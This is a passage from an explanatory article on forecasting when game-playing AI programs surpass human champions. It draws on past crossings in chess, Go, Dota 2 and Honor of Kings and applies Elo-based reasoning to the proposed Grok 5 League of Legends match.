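| Chess | Deep Thought beats Bent Larsen, November 1988 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, May 1997 | 8½ years |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar beats two professionals, December 2018 | not yet | 8 years so far |

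Three of the eight crossings took less than a year, four took about two years or less, and six took less than five. With so few games, a cautious forecaster can add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count before calculating the percentage. That gives a 40% chance of a crossing within a year, 50% within two years and 70% within five.

In several rows, the length of the crossing depends on what counts as its end. The crossing in Go took 19 months if it ended with the win over Ke Jie, and the one in chess took about 17 years if it ended when programs were clearly ahead. The Dota 2 and Honor of Kings programs played with only some of each game's heroes. The table probably also overrepresents short crossings, because it is easy to overlook a game in which programs have stayed near professional level for years without a famous match.

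Outsiders can get even less warning than the table suggests. DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui less than two months before the program beat Lee.

### Weighing the formula against the record

The formula is based on facts about one program, but the values entered for them can be badly wrong. Past crossings give an estimate that isn't specific to the program but includes the delays that developers never plan for. A forecaster can combine the two estimates by averaging them on a logarithmic scale, on which one year and four years average to two.

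The seven completed crossings average 1.7 years on that scale, and a typical one is within a factor of three of the average, between about seven months and five years. The average excludes StarCraft II because its long wait comes mostly from a project ending, which the survival calculation already covers.

The usual rule is to weight each estimate by one over the square of its likely error. How far to trust this formula depends on where its numbers came from, and the error factors in this table are rough judgements. For comparison, the last tenfold increase in Craftax added about half the predicted points, and measured rates in different games differ by more than a factor of two.

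| Where the formula's numbers come from | Likely error | Weight on the formula | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several dated versions of this program | factor of 2 | 70% | 1.3 years | 4.2 years |
| Rates from another game | factor of 3 | 50% | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |
| Guesses | factor of 5 | 30% | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

Past crossings barely change the forecast for the fast program, because its 1.2 years was already typical. They shorten the forecast for the slow program, because most programs that got this close to the champion closed the gap in less than six years. The combined forecast must still account for the chance that the project ends first. At 4.2 years and a 30% annual chance of ending, the slow project has a 22% chance of reaching the crossing.

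### What one new match result should change

A new result should first change the estimated gap, and the crossing time then changes in proportion. Suppose a forecaster puts the gap at 300 points, give or take 100, and the program then wins two of five games against the champion. A 40% score alone would imply a gap of only 70 points. But a program 300 points behind wins at least two games out of five about 17% of the time, so five games are not enough to discard the earlier estimate. Combining that estimate with the new result by Bayes' rule gives a gap of about 240 points, and the slow program's crossing time falls from 6 years to 4.8.

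If the program won 8 of 20 games instead of 2 of 5, its score would still be 40%, but the estimated gap would fall to about 160 points and the crossing time to a little over three years. Losing all five games would raise the estimated gap only to about 335 points, because a program 300 points behind loses all five 44% of the time.

The forecaster should move the estimate less if the company revealed the result only after winning, or if the terms favoured the machine, as they did in AlphaStar's first matches.

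To estimate how fast the program is improving, the forecaster needs a second result some months after the first, against opponents of known strength and under the same conditions.

### The Grok 5 challenge

League of Legends is a useful test of the method because the challenge is public and the program's strength is unknown. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that xAI's Grok 5 play the best human team in 2026, viewing the game through a camera and playing at human speed. Sheep Esports (2025) reports that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted at once, and that Marc Merrill, who co-founded the game's publisher, Riot Games, replied "Let's Discuss". Most people who commented expected T1 to win.

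T1's star, Faker, agreed, telling a press conference on 18 December that his team could win even though AI had perhaps already beaten humans at chess (Outlook Respawn, 2025). He later discussed the match on Korean television with Lee Sedol, who warned that it would be extremely dangerous for Faker if nobody limited the machine's reactions. Faker replied that the two sides would set such a limit, so that judgement and positioning would decide the match (NOWnews, *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*).

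No match appears to have taken place by early December 2026, and xAI does not appear to have published any games or rating for Grok 5. The model is late. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave its expected launch as the first quarter of 2026, but on 10 November 2026 Musk was still describing it as a future model that should overtake a rival company's within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). In the spring, International Business Times mentioned rumours that some very successful accounts on the Korean server belonged to an AI in training. xAI had not confirmed the rumours, and a forecaster can't use them to estimate an Elo gap.

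The opponent has changed too, because Musk challenged the best human team and T1 no longer holds the world title. The Chinese team Bilibili Gaming beat T1 3–1 in the semifinal and won the title by beating Gen.G 3–1 in the final on 14 November 2026 (Global Times, 2026). T1 may still be about as strong as Bilibili Gaming, since a team equal to its opponent has a 31% chance of losing a best-of-five series 3–1 or 3–0. But a forecast has to specify which team the program must beat.

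### The nearest precedent: Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a mobile game from the Chinese company Tencent. Like League of Legends and Dota 2, it has two teams of five that fight to destroy each other's base. Tencent's researchers built a program called Juewu to play it, and tested the program more thoroughly than anyone has tested one for a similar game.

Synced (2018) reported in December 2018 that an early version had beaten the world's top human player, but the underlying research covered only where heroes should go on the map, not how they should fight. Tencent's researchers then built a program for one-on-one games, which need no teamwork. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes best-of-five matches against five leading professionals, each playing a favourite hero. The program won four of the matches 3–0 and the other 3–1. It also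 won all but four of 2,100 games against members of the public, who could earn a $600 phone by beating it.

On 1 August 2019 the program won a five-on-five match against professionals in Kuala Lumpur, according to Pandaily's *AI Bests E-sports Professionals in Mobile Game Honor of Kings* (2019). *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the decisive test, in which Tencent held weekly matches against current professional teams from 13 February to 30 April 2020 and encouraged them to try different strategies. The program won 40 of 42 matches, or 95.2%. The 95% confidence interval is 84% to 99%, which corresponds to a lead of 285 to 890 Elo points. This lead is over professional teams as a group, so the lead over the best team was probably smaller.

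Tencent came close to matching the program's speed to a human's. The program responded in 193 milliseconds and averaged 80.5 actions a minute, compared with 80.3 for top players. Its share of bursts at 300 or more actions a minute was 5%, compared with 4% for the players.

However, the program received 9,227 numbers and a set of simplified maps straight from the game's software instead of looking at a screen. Its success therefore shows that a program can outplay professional teams at roughly human speed, but not that it could do so through a camera.

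Tencent also had to deal with the large number of heroes. With 17 heroes there are 4.9 million ways to form two teams, and with 40 there are 214 billion. When OpenAI tried to add heroes to its Dota 2 program, up to 25, training became unacceptably slow and the program played worse. Tencent's researchers saw the same thing. A program that learned only ten heroes quickly reached professional level, but one that trained on random teams from all 40 was still 400 Elo points below that mark after 480 hours.

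Training in stages solved this. Small networks first learned to play with fixed teams of ten heroes. A single larger network then learned to imitate them all, and finally practised with random teams. Training took 336 hours on 320 graphics processors and 35,000 ordinary processors. The formula would not have accounted for this, because it assumes that more computation would close the 400-point gap, when the method itself had stalled.

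The public test was also unusually demanding. For five days in May 2020, only players at about the game's highest rank could enter. They could play as often as they liked and earned a title and in-game rewards for winning. The program won 97.7% of 642,047 matches.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games*, trained a Tencent program only to imitate recorded human games. It was competitive with players of the highest public rank, whereas Tencent's self-play program beat professional teams. A League of Legends program that learned mainly by imitating people might likewise fall short of the best teams.

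Li and colleagues note that Honor of Kings is simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer abilities for each hero and shorter games. But OpenAI Five took a similar time to overtake the best teams in Dota 2, although with fewer heroes. The two cases suggest that a large company could build a specialized League of Legends program, with direct access to the game's data, that overtakes the best teams within a year or so of its first win over professionals.

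### General-purpose models as players

Grok 5, by contrast, is a general-purpose model, like the ones behind chatbots, and would have to play from images. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three such models on 36 short tasks in League of Legends, such as reaching a certain level, buying an item or killing an opponent. The models saw screenshots and controlled the mouse and keyboard while the game kept running. Two people, each with more than 200 games of experience, together completed all the tasks.

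The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 9 of the 36 tasks. Most tasks had no computer-controlled opponents, and the rest had beginner-level ones. Even so, in 324 attempts, no model scored a kill, or helped a teammate score one, when a task required it. All but two successes came from collecting resources and developing a character.

Speed was part of the problem. At its fastest setting, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 7.5 seconds to reply, nearly 40 times as long as Tencent's program. When it reasoned for longer, it took 16.7 seconds and completed only six tasks. In one case its character was fighting monsters when the model began a reply that took 145 seconds. The character died during the wait, and the first screenshot after the model acted showed an inactivity warning. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash replied faster, in under three seconds at its fastest setting, but it completed only two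 tasks, and in one recorded game it kept clicking in the wrong places.

Yu did not test Grok, and the results can't be converted into an Elo gap because the tasks do not measure playing strength. But they show that the leading models of 2026 are far below professional level in this game. In StarCraft II, too, the best language-model agents have beaten only the game's built-in opponents, which are also far below that level.

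As of late 2026, no published games show a general-purpose model playing either of these strategy games at professional strength. A claim that one plays a slower game, such as chess or poker, at that level would need the same evidence as for any other program, which is enough games against rated professionals without help from a specialized engine.

### A forecast for Grok 5

The crossing-time formula doesn't apply to Grok 5 yet, because it starts from professional level and no general-purpose model has been shown to play that well. A forecaster can instead multiply three probabilities: that xAI runs a serious project and agrees on terms with a top team, that the program reaches professional level in time, and that it then surpasses the best team before the deadline.

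| Deadline | Serious project and agreed match | Professional level through a camera | Surpasses the best team | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 20% | 30% | 20% | about 1% |
| End of 2028 | 35% | 50% | 40% | 7% |

The figures in the first two columns are judgements. The chance for the end of 2026 is close to zero because xAI has less than four weeks left and has not released the model. A year after the challenge there is still no date, and OpenAI's training run for Dota 2 took ten months, so even a project that began in January 2027 would probably not reach professional level until late that year. The third column comes from past crossings. One of the eight took less than six months and three took less than a year, which gives 20% and 40% after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

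Progress could be faster if Grok 5 wrote and trained a small, fast network to play the game instead of choosing every click itself. That would avoid the slow replies, and the Honor of Kings result suggests that such a network could become very strong. Both sides would have to agree on whether a win by that network counted as a win for Grok 5. A forecaster who expects xAI to take this approach and the opposing team to accept it should raise the middle figures considerably.

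The forecast would change most if xAI published a series of games against a full-time professional team and its program, playing through a camera at human speed, had won some of them. The first two chances would then matter much less, and, based on past crossings, the program would have about a 40% chance of surpassing the best team within a year.
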